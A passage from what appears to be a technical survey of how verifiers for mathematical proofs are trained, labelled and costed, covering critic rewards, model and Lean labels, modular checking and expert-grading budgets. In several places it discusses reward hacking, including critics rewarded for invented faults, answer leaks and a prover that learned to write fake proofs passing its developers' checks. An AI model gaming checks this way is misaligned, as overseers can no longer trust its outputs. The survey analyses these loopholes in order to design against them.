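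No term in this reward measures whether the reported fault exists. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the solver fixes 30% of its wrong answers just by trying again. A critique that rejects a wrong answer for an invented reason earns 1.3 if the solver ignores the reason. A critique that finds the real error and doubles the success rate earns 1.6. Training still favors finding the real error, but much less strongly than with DeepSeek's reward, which is zero for an invented error. A critic could also earn the full reward by solving the problem itself and putting the answer in its critique. The team screened its imitation examples for such leaks.

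Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, showed what happens when the reward depends only on the solver's revised answer. They tried three versions:

- Paying 1 for a correct revision made the critic too cautious. It spoiled fewer right answers but hardly helped to correct wrong ones.
- Subtracting the score of the original answer had the same effect. This is unsurprising, because the original score is the same whatever the critique contains, so the subtraction doesn't change which critique earns most.
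- Paying 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right one made the critic too aggressive. If its advice repairs wrong answers as often as it spoils right ones, it gains by urging a change even when the answer has an 80% chance of being right.

A critic that is too cautious about flagging errors accepts wrong solutions, and one that is too aggressive rejects correct ones, so a proof verifier rewarded only for the revised proof could make either mistake.

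Xi and colleagues solved this by first training the critic on verdicts, then adding the reward for correct revisions while keeping a smaller reward for verdicts. On the MATH test set, a small Qwen solver scored 36.9% alone, 44.2% with a critic trained by imitation and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. The critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, up from 66.5%. Skipping the first stage lowered solver accuracy by only one point, and dropping the verdict reward from the second stage lowered it by 1.3.

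These were small models from 2025, and the mathematics tests all had final answers. The results support training a critic to judge and help at the same time, but neither method can label a proof.

### Labels from other models

A stronger model can label a proof directly. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, combined several models' verdicts and used people only for spot checks:

1. Four models write proofs of contest problems. Depending on the prompt, they write a new proof, rephrase a published one or fill in steps that the team has hidden. Each combination of problem source, prompt and model is a "slice".
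2. DeepSeek-R1 judges each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge it once each. The team keeps the proof only if all five verdicts agree.
3. People check a sample from each slice in three rounds, reaching about 2.5% of its proofs and at least 30. The team discards the whole slice if their agreement with the models is below 75% in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third.

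The team accepted 18 of 30 slices, and in those, people agreed with the models 94.3% of the time on average. The checking took under 100 hours, and the team estimated that grading every proof by hand would have taken at least 1,200. The models labeled 15,076 of the 20,904 examples in the final training set. Most of the rest were published solutions and deliberately worthless proofs.

The spot checks can reveal a slice where the models' labels are often wrong, but they don't correct individual labels in the slices that pass. Requiring agreement also removes the proofs that are hardest for the models to judge, much as DeepSeek's automatic procedure discards proofs without a clear label.

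| Verifier | Accuracy on ProofVerifier's test | Accuracy on OPC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 8B | 71.6% | 70.8% |
| OPC-R1-8B, trained on about 3,000 human labels | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| ProofVerifier-8B | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| ProofVerifier-32B | 82.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the judges | 74.5% | 82.7% |

OPC is a separate collection of proofs graded by people. ProofVerifier-8B had the higher average, but each of the two 8B verifiers did better on the test from its own project, so we can't tell from this comparison whether many model labels are better than a few thousand human ones.

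These are plain accuracies, and a verifier that accepted every proof would have scored 59% on ProofVerifier's test. The team's breakdown by error type implies that the 8B verifier rejected only about 57% of invalid proofs, up from 44% before training. It accepted about 90% of valid proofs before and after training. The verifier's reward depended only on its verdict, which leaves open the loophole that led DeepSeek to build a meta-verifier. A second model screened the critiques only for repetition, broken text and abrupt conclusions, not for false mathematical claims.

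### How blind spots pass from teacher to student

A student verifier can learn to ignore its teacher's random mistakes but not its consistent ones. Suppose a teacher mislabels 10% of proofs. If the mistakes are random, most labels for every kind of proof are still right, and the student earns the most reward by judging every kind correctly. Now suppose the mislabeled proofs all assume that a shortest curve exists without proving it, and the teacher accepts every proof that does this. The student then earns the most reward by accepting them too. More labels from the same teacher will reinforce the error.

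Requiring several models to agree removes the mistakes that only one of them makes. This helps explain how ProofVerifier-32B could outscore two of its teachers on the team's own test. Mistakes that all the models share stay in the labels. If 5.7% of the 15,076 model labels were wrong, and every wrong label was on a flawed proof that all the judges had passed, about one in seven flawed proofs would have been labelled correct, training the verifier to accept them. The real share is probably lower, since some disagreements will have been of other kinds.

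Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano, a prover with 4 billion parameters, on another model's grades, without training a verifier first. The grader, gpt-oss-20b, scored each proof from 0 to 7 against a marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes, which listed results that earned points, common mistakes that earned none, and specific deductions.

The team chose the grader for use with GRPO, which uses only the difference between a proof's grade and the average grade for the same problem. They therefore measured each grader's error on that difference. If the right grades are 2, 4 and 6, a grader that gives 3, 5 and 7 has an error of zero, because adding one point to every grade doesn't change the differences.

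On 438 human-graded solutions, gpt-oss-20b had an average error of 1.21 points with a strict prompt and 1.56 with a simple one. On proofs more like those in training, gpt-oss-120b was only slightly more accurate, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.19 for gpt-oss-20b, so the team used the cheaper, smaller model. Adding a reference solution raised the smaller model's error to 1.26, although Ma and colleagues had found that a reference solution helped o3.

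| Stage of training | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After imitating DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning with the grader | 40.0% | 44.9% |

Nearly all of QED-Nano's improvement on IMO-ProofBench came from imitating DeepSeek's prover, which DeepSeek had trained with mathematicians' grades and a meta-verifier. QED-Nano therefore benefited from earlier human grades, although its own rewards required no new ones. Reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench, though the training grader used a prompt adapted from that benchmark.

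Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes, supplied the reference grades for one of the two grader tests, and graded the final results. If it consistently overlooks a kind of error, the schemes might not penalize that error and the final scores might not show it. Humans read a sample of QED-Nano's proofs, which provides a little protection against this.

### Labels from Lean

Lean cannot be persuaded by a plausible argument, which makes it an attractive teacher. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used it to label proofs written in natural language:

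1. A Claude model receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step is a sentence of ordinary mathematics, paired with Lean code for the same step. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so it can't correct its mistakes.
2. Lean checks the steps in order. Those before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect.
3. A second model call decides whether the mathematics was wrong or only the code, and may try once to repair the code. If the whole proof compiles, this call checks that the sentences match the code.

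The team started from about 17,800 theorems and obtained 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps. The verifier trains only on the sentences and labels, without any Lean code.

Claude Opus 5 then reviewed a sample without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs that the procedure had labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. Lean rarely passes a bad step, but it can reject a sound one because the code is clumsy or cites a lemma in the wrong form. The team removed the types of failure that mostly came from the code. In the two largest types that remained, Opus 5 still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Those two types make up roughly half the remaining errors, so perhaps a fifth or more of the "flawed" proofs have a sound step marked as their first mistake. Opus 5 could have missed real errors, which would make the true share lower.

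Training on failed Lean code likely biases a verifier toward rejecting good proofs. ProofVerifier has the opposite bias, because when its judges miss the same errors, the verifier learns to accept bad proofs.

The reward gives 70% of its weight to the step labels and 30% to the overall verdict. On a flawed proof, the first part is

$$R_{\text{step}} = R_c \times R_i,$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct and $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If a proof contains both kinds, giving every step the same label makes $R_{\text{step}}$ zero. As with OPV, a verifier can earn full reward for the right labels with an invented reason.

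The team trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on these labels and, separately, on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, every step right | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.7% | 78.3% |
| Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy | 37.1% | 63.1% | 72.8% | 86.0% |
| ProcessBench, F1 | 74.3% | 83.0% | 74.9% | 84.7% |
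| PRMBench, first error found | 42.5% | 43.3% | 47.4% | 48.6% |
| IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy | 53.8% | 57.0% | 66.4% | 85.4% |

The 74.7% is the share of proofs in which the verifier labeled every step correctly, so its accuracy on single steps must be higher. LeanPRM-Bench was made with the same procedure and Claude models as the training data, which favors LeanPRM. The other four tests are better evidence, and LeanPRM's verifier won three of them. On the fourth, ProcessBench, it scored 8.1 points below the PRM800K verifier.

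Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think different grading conventions explain most of this loss. LeanPRM counts any unjustified step as an error, while ProcessBench counts one only if it affects whether the solution is valid. The solutions in ProcessBench are also short, like those in PRM800K.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using Lean instead of people to label the training data. PRM800K contains solutions with final answers, while LeanPRM contains proofs, so some of the gain may come from training on proofs. A fairer test would have people or a model label the LeanPRM proofs, then compare verifiers trained on those labels with the one trained on Lean's. Responses in the wrong format counted as mistakes, which is probably why the untrained model scored below chance on Hard2Verify.

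The verifier was modestly better at selecting correct proofs. Given 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for a random choice.

Lean can supply labels that strong language models get wrong. Four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all disagreed with the benchmark's labels on the same 26 of LeanPRM-Bench's 200 proofs. In one, the theorem asks for two distinct numbers at which a sum of quadratics is zero. The attempt proves an inequality, defines a new symbol and stops. All four models accepted all nineteen steps, but a version of the LeanPRM verifier trained for longer flagged the last step. Some of the other 25 disagreements may come from LeanPRM's conventions or incorrect labels rather than from errors by the models.

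### Checking a proof in modules

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives natural-language proofs the structure of formal ones. The method needs no labels because it uses an existing model without further training. The model rewrites a proof as modules, each with premises $P$, a conclusion $c$ and an argument $\pi$ that derives $c$ from $P$. Modules may use each other's conclusions, but not circularly, and a lemma can inherit assumptions from the section that contains it.

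The model checks each module separately, assuming the conclusions that module relies on are correct. The system then makes another call to review all the reported errors and decide which ones matter at the user's chosen strictness. This is close to what a meta-verifier does. The system repeats the procedure several times and applies the unanimity rule.

An attempted proof of a 2024 olympiad problem shows why this helps. One lemma established that a set could not contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma assumed that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is a stronger claim, since $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies only the first condition. The rewritten version places the exact premise next to the argument where it is misused.

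With GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, this method and a direct reading of the proof each found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the method reported fewer false errors. On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed, the method found significantly more of the errors than direct reading did, again with fewer false reports. Some of the reports counted as false could be real errors, because the test counted only the disclosed errors as real.

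This method depends on the rewriting being faithful. If the model fills a gap while dividing the proof into modules, the modules may all pass even though the original proof is incomplete. Naik and colleagues saw small models make a similar mistake when reading proofs directly. Barkallah and colleagues reduce the risk by having the model compare the rewritten proof with the original and fix any differences, but the same model could miss the same gap again.

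### Does formal checking make learned verifiers unnecessary?

Barkallah and colleagues wrote in a May 2026 paper that formalizing research mathematics could take months or years of expert effort. In October, Armstrong (2026), a mathematician at the CNRS and Sorbonne University, reported in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that he and his collaborators had formalized several results in two to three weeks. His own 145-page paper took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of Lean, and a well-known theorem on fluid flow took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines.

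Armstrong recommends a $200 Claude or ChatGPT subscription, ideally both. He himself has several subscriptions, though, and runs the agents on a server with many processors. One agent maps how the statements in the proof depend on each other, then directs up to twelve others that write and audit the code.

For a single important theorem, this makes formal checking a realistic alternative to a learned verifier. It is less suited to training, where QED-Nano's grader had to score 1,024 proofs per batch. Olympiad proofs are much shorter than Armstrong's papers, but an agent would still have to formalize each one. On hard problems, most of the proofs would also be wrong. If the agents failed to formalize a proof, the cause could be a real gap, a definition missing from Lean's library or a limit of the agents.

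A successful formalization can also prove a theorem without showing that the written proof is valid. The earlier proof that $n^3 - n$ is a multiple of 24 for odd $n$ had an invalid last step, but the theorem was true. An agent could add the missing line and produce a correct Lean proof, but using that result to grade the written proof would reward the prover for bad reasoning. LeanPRM avoids this by tying each sentence of the written proof to its own piece of code and allowing only minor repairs.

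Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists four questions from Xena's November post to ask before trusting a claim that Lean has checked a theorem: whether the Lean statement matches the written one, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel (the small program that checks each Lean proof) also accepts the proof.

The question about the statement is the hardest to automate. Xena gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

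$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \implies a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

The statement looks right but is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone had also required $n < 3$ by accident, no $n$ would meet both that and the existing condition on $n$, and Lean would accept a proof at once.

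Checking the statement can itself be a large job. The Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. Xena reported not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The code's proof of the theorem is strong evidence that the definitions are right, since wrong definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

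A correct statement may also cover less than readers expect. One of OpenAI's October papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Artificial Wasteland checked the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages, and six kernels accepted all of them, but thirteen statements on those pages claimed more than the files prove.

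Armstrong has the key statements written in Lean and then frozen, so that agents can't make them easier to prove. Somebody still has to notice if a frozen statement was wrong to begin with.

Compiling the code mostly requires computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, but succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

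Kernel errors are a smaller worry than they were in the summer. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers added four more kernels after researchers found bugs in August 2026. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. Breitner, who supervised the work, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that the Lean community used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked to. LongCat-Flash-Prover learned to write fake proofs that got past its developers' own checks, which is a reason to examine the software around the kernel carefully too.

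Formal checking can therefore replace a learned verifier when the goal is to establish a theorem and a person can confirm what the Lean statement means. A learned verifier is still needed to score written arguments, explain their faults to a prover or handle proofs that nobody has formalized. A critic and a meta-verifier could also compare a Lean statement with the written theorem, since a criticism such as "this version allows zero" is specific enough for a second model to check.

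| Source of labels or verdicts | Used by | Human labor | What it can check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians' grades | DeepSeek, in its early rounds | Experts grade proofs and critiques | Proofs the experts can follow | Repeats errors the graders miss |
| Known final answers | Tang and colleagues; Xi and colleagues | Almost none once the answers exist | Problems with a checkable answer | Right verdict for a wrong reason; too cautious or too aggressive |
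| Agreement among models | Yang and colleagues | Spot checks, under 100 hours | Proofs on which the models agree | Accepts flaws that all the models miss |
| One model's marks against a scheme | Qu and colleagues | Little beyond choosing the grader | Problems with a marking scheme | Rewards errors that the scheme or grader overlooks |
| Lean results for paired steps | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | None for the labels | Theorems already stated in Lean | Marks sound steps as errors |
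| Separate checks of modules, no training | Barkallah and colleagues | None | Proofs the model can rewrite faithfully | Approves a rewrite that differs from the original |
| A complete Lean proof | Armstrong | Someone must check the statement | Whether the Lean statement is true | The statement means something else |

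## Counting the cost of labels and compute

A developer pays for expert time mostly once, while collecting labels, but pays for compute during training and again each time the verifier is run on a proof. Few projects have published figures for either cost.

### Hours of expert time

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful figure for how long it takes to label proofs. In the study, 48 experts graded about 1,360 model-written proofs of university-level problems in their own fields. They scored each proof, justified the score and marked the errors, which took over 1,000 hours in total, or at least 44 minutes per proof. Where possible, two experts graded each proof and a third settled disagreements, so a single careful reading probably took 20 to 25 minutes.

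Yes-or-no verdicts can be quicker. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 former olympiad contestants and national finalists label 5,062 competition proofs in four weeks, with a short reason for each label. Even working full time, the judges would have averaged only about 25 minutes per proof. After the first few hundred proofs, they also saw a model's list of possible faults, which they said made them faster and more accurate. They agreed with the model's own verdicts about as often as before, so they probably weren't just following it. They could still have overlooked errors missing from the lists.

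In the CriticGPT study, contractors took a median of around 50 minutes to write one critique of a short piece of code. McAleese and colleagues give the size of their training set in tokens. Dividing the totals by the averages suggests it had about 7,300 pieces of code with planted bugs, 5,700 unmodified pieces and 45,000 model critiques to rate. If each planted-bug example took 50 minutes in all, those examples alone would have taken about 6,100 hours. More experienced reviewers also rechecked some ratings, typically 14% of a contractor's tasks.

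Kong and colleagues trained their verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations. At 44 minutes each, these would have taken about 1,500 hours.

DeepSeek's labels can't be priced because Shao and colleagues don't report how many grades they collected, how many mathematicians took part or how long the grading took. They don't report training compute either. As a guide, 5,000 grades at 22 minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, and DeepSeek needed separate grades for proofs and critiques.

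### Mistakes in the expert grades

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, and they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the other, then

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 0.904,$$

which gives an error rate of about 5%. Even a perfect verifier would therefore match only about 95% of the labels. GPT-5 matched 90.8%. A small model that Dekoninck and colleagues trained on the labels matched 88.1%, although the ProofVerifier team later measured 82.0% for it. A verifier that scored well above 95% would probably have learned some of the judges' mistakes.

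The 5% average may hide a larger problem with the "correct" labels, because most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked an error. Suppose they all did. Let $w$ be the share of proofs that are wrong and $u$ the share of wrong proofs that a judge overlooks. The judges labeled 57% of proofs incorrect, so

$$w(1-u) = 0.57, \qquad 2wu(1-u) = 0.096.$$

This gives $u \approx 8\%$ and $w \approx 62\%$. About 5% of all proofs would be flawed but labeled correct, or roughly one in eight of those labeled correct. A second judge would catch most of these if the two judges tended to miss different errors, but would double the cost.

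Experts agree less often when they use a finer scale. Ospanov and colleagues found that two experts gave the same mark out of seven to only 58% of solutions, and marks within one point of each other to 85%. Ma and colleagues had two experts grade more than 40% of their solutions and discuss any gap of more than one point. Discussion resolves differences but can't reveal an error that both experts missed.

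Research problems are even harder to grade. In *IMProofBench* (2025), graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Some disagreed because the second grader didn't know that a result the model cited was real and applied to the problem. The low agreement on logic is a problem for meta-verifiers, which have to learn from people's judgments of whether a reported fault is real.

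Mathematicians can also have different standards for proofs. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The participants disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found strong consensus on typical proofs that use standard methods, but disagreement over proofs that use controversial methods such as visual inference.

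Collecting more grades averages out individual grading mistakes, but it can't determine which standard to apply. The developer has to choose a standard and write it into the rubric before grading starts.

### Checking the models that replace experts

Model graders save most of these hours, but they make different mistakes from experts. Gonzalez and colleagues found that experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 had the closest pass rate of the seven models, at 72.2%, but many of its errors cancelled out in that total. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched the experts best across most fields, still passed 38.0% of the proofs they failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them.

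The bias also varied by field. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick's scores in combinatorics were 0.36 too high on average, while Grok 4's in complex analysis were 0.15 too low. Experts in complex analysis often accept standard steps without a full derivation, but the models tended to penalize such steps. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric hardly changed its agreement with the experts.

These models are no longer the best available, but a developer using newer ones should still check them in each field. Checking fifty proofs in each of ten fields would take about 370 hours at 44 minutes per proof. If the pass rate were similar, each field would have only about 16 flawed proofs, and an estimated false accept rate of 40% would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

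### Compute for an olympiad and for training

NVIDIA's entry in the 2026 olympiad generated about 2.31 billion tokens and used about 4,800 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour is one GPU-hour). If we count each problem's usage only until its submitted proof became available, the totals fall to 707 million tokens and 1,464 GPU-hours, about 31% of the full amounts.

Much of the rest went on problems 3 and 6, which used 56% of all the tokens and earned two points. Moshkov and colleagues let the search on problem 6 continue after the contest deadline, and it used another 610 million tokens to find a proof that independent mathematicians unofficially gave 4 out of 7. Under a strict verifier, the problems that the prover can't solve can easily use the most tokens, because no proof passes and the search keeps going.

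NVIDIA avoided the cost of human grades for fine-tuning by using examples written by models. About 70% of these examples trained the model to check work rather than write or revise proofs.

Checking took up much less of the hardware in reinforcement learning, where 16 of the 272 machines in each run judged proofs. NVIDIA had dropped DeepSeek's reward for the prover's self-review. Keeping it would have required another 16 machines, about 6% more, if judging the self-reviews had taken as much compute as judging the proofs.

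### A budget for 10,000 proofs

Suppose a developer labels 10,000 proofs with DeepSeek's automatic procedure, using 16 critiques per proof and three meta-checks for each critique that reports a fault. If half the critiques report a fault, the system makes 160,000 critiques and $80{,}000 \times 3 = 240{,}000$ meta-checks. In general, the number of model calls is

$$N n (1 + f m),$$

where $N$ is the number of proofs, $n$ the critiques per proof, $f$ the share of critiques that report a fault, and $m$ the meta-checks for each of those. The last column of the table converts the total into ordinary votes, assuming that a meta-check costs as much as a critique.

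| Critiques reporting a fault | Meta-checks | Total calls | Votes per proof for the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48,000 | 208,000 | 21 |
| 25% | 120,000 | 280,000 | 28 |
| 50% | 240,000 | 400,000 | 40 |
| 80% | 384,000 | 544,000 | 54 |

Harder problems will usually cost more, because more of the proofs are flawed and more critiques report faults.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports that grading an olympiad proof in May 2026 cost an average of $0.0016 with gpt-oss-120b, $0.035 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting and $0.162 with Claude Opus 4.7. At those prices, 400,000 calls would cost about $640, $14,000 and $65,000 respectively. The graders had a reference solution, so reviewing proofs without one could cost more. Experts spending 44 minutes on each proof would need about 7,300 hours to grade the same 10,000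 proofs, which would cost roughly $370,000 at an assumed $50 an hour.

The developer can run fewer meta-checks without changing any labels. Two matching verdicts decide a majority of three, so the third check is necessary only when the first two differ. If each check is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the first two differ in 18% of cases, and the 240,000 meta-checks fall to about 174,000. If one confirmed critique is enough to label a proof, the system can also check the critiques with the lowest score first and stop when it confirms one.

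### Would the same money buy better votes?

The answer depends heavily on how often the verifier invents faults. The table uses the earlier example, in which a fifth of the proofs are valid, each critique has a 20% chance of finding a real flaw, and each meta-check is right 90% of the time. It compares meta-verification with voting at about the same number of calls, for one verifier that invents a fault in 10% of its reviews of valid proofs and another that does so in 1%.

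| Invented faults | Method | Flawed proofs caught | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 critiques and about 9 meta-checks | 97% | 4% |
| 10% | 25 votes, reject after four objections | 77% | 24% |
| 1% | 16 critiques and about 8 meta-checks | 97% | under 1% |
| 1% | 24 votes, reject after two objections | 97% | 2% |

With the less reliable verifier, the second layer is clearly worth the money. With the more reliable one, voting does almost as well and doesn't require anyone to grade critiques. The calculation assumes that all mistakes are independent, but in real votes they often aren't. OSVerify's advantage over voting at equal compute suggests that repeated mistaken objections can make voting considerably less useful than it looks here.

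A meta-verifier used only in training adds no compute when the verifier is run afterwards. Kong and colleagues used theirs as a training reward, then graded new proofs with eight passes of the verifier alone. Eleven model configurations wrote four proofs of each of 245 problems, so grading all 10,780 proofs took about 86,000 verifier calls. If half of those critiques had reported faults and each of that half had needed three meta-checks, grading would have taken another 129,000 calls. Without the meta-verifier, however, nothing filters out the false faults that the trained verifier still reports.

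### Which cost to accept

Human grades are most valuable in a new field, or for a new standard of proof, where nobody knows how far to trust the models. For a test set, it is probably better to have two specialists grade each of a few hundred proofs than to have a single specialist grade twice as many. With only one grader, a verifier that finds an error the grader missed will be marked wrong.

More votes make sense when the verifier rarely reports faults that aren't there and its mistakes vary from one pass to the next. The voting rule should depend on which kind of error is worse. Grayzel tested three inexpensive models on 1,000 olympiad proofs, again with reference solutions. Human graders had passed 85.5% of the proofs that all three models accepted, compared with 74.4% of those that a majority accepted. But requiring unanimity accepted only 77.7% of the proofs that the humans had passed,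 while majority voting accepted 91.2%. Adding voters doesn't always help. On a smaller sample, the majority vote agreed with human graders slightly less often than the best of the three models did alone, and cost about five times as much.

A meta-verifier is likely to be a better use of the money if the verifier often reports faults that don't exist and experts can agree on which reported faults are real.

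Self-training is suitable when there are far more proofs than experts could read and the models already judge that kind of proof well. The developer should still pay for human checks in every round. Checking 2.5% of 10,000 proofs, about the share that the ProofVerifier team checked, would take around 180 hours at 44 minutes each.

Formal checking is the best choice for a few important theorems, if an expert can take the time to confirm that the Lean statements mean what they should. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of research in theoretical computer science, independent experts agreed 90% of the time on the natural-language claims and 93% of the time on the formal proofs. Formalizing all 10,000 proofs in the budget would be much less practical, because even at one hour each it would take a single machine more than a year.
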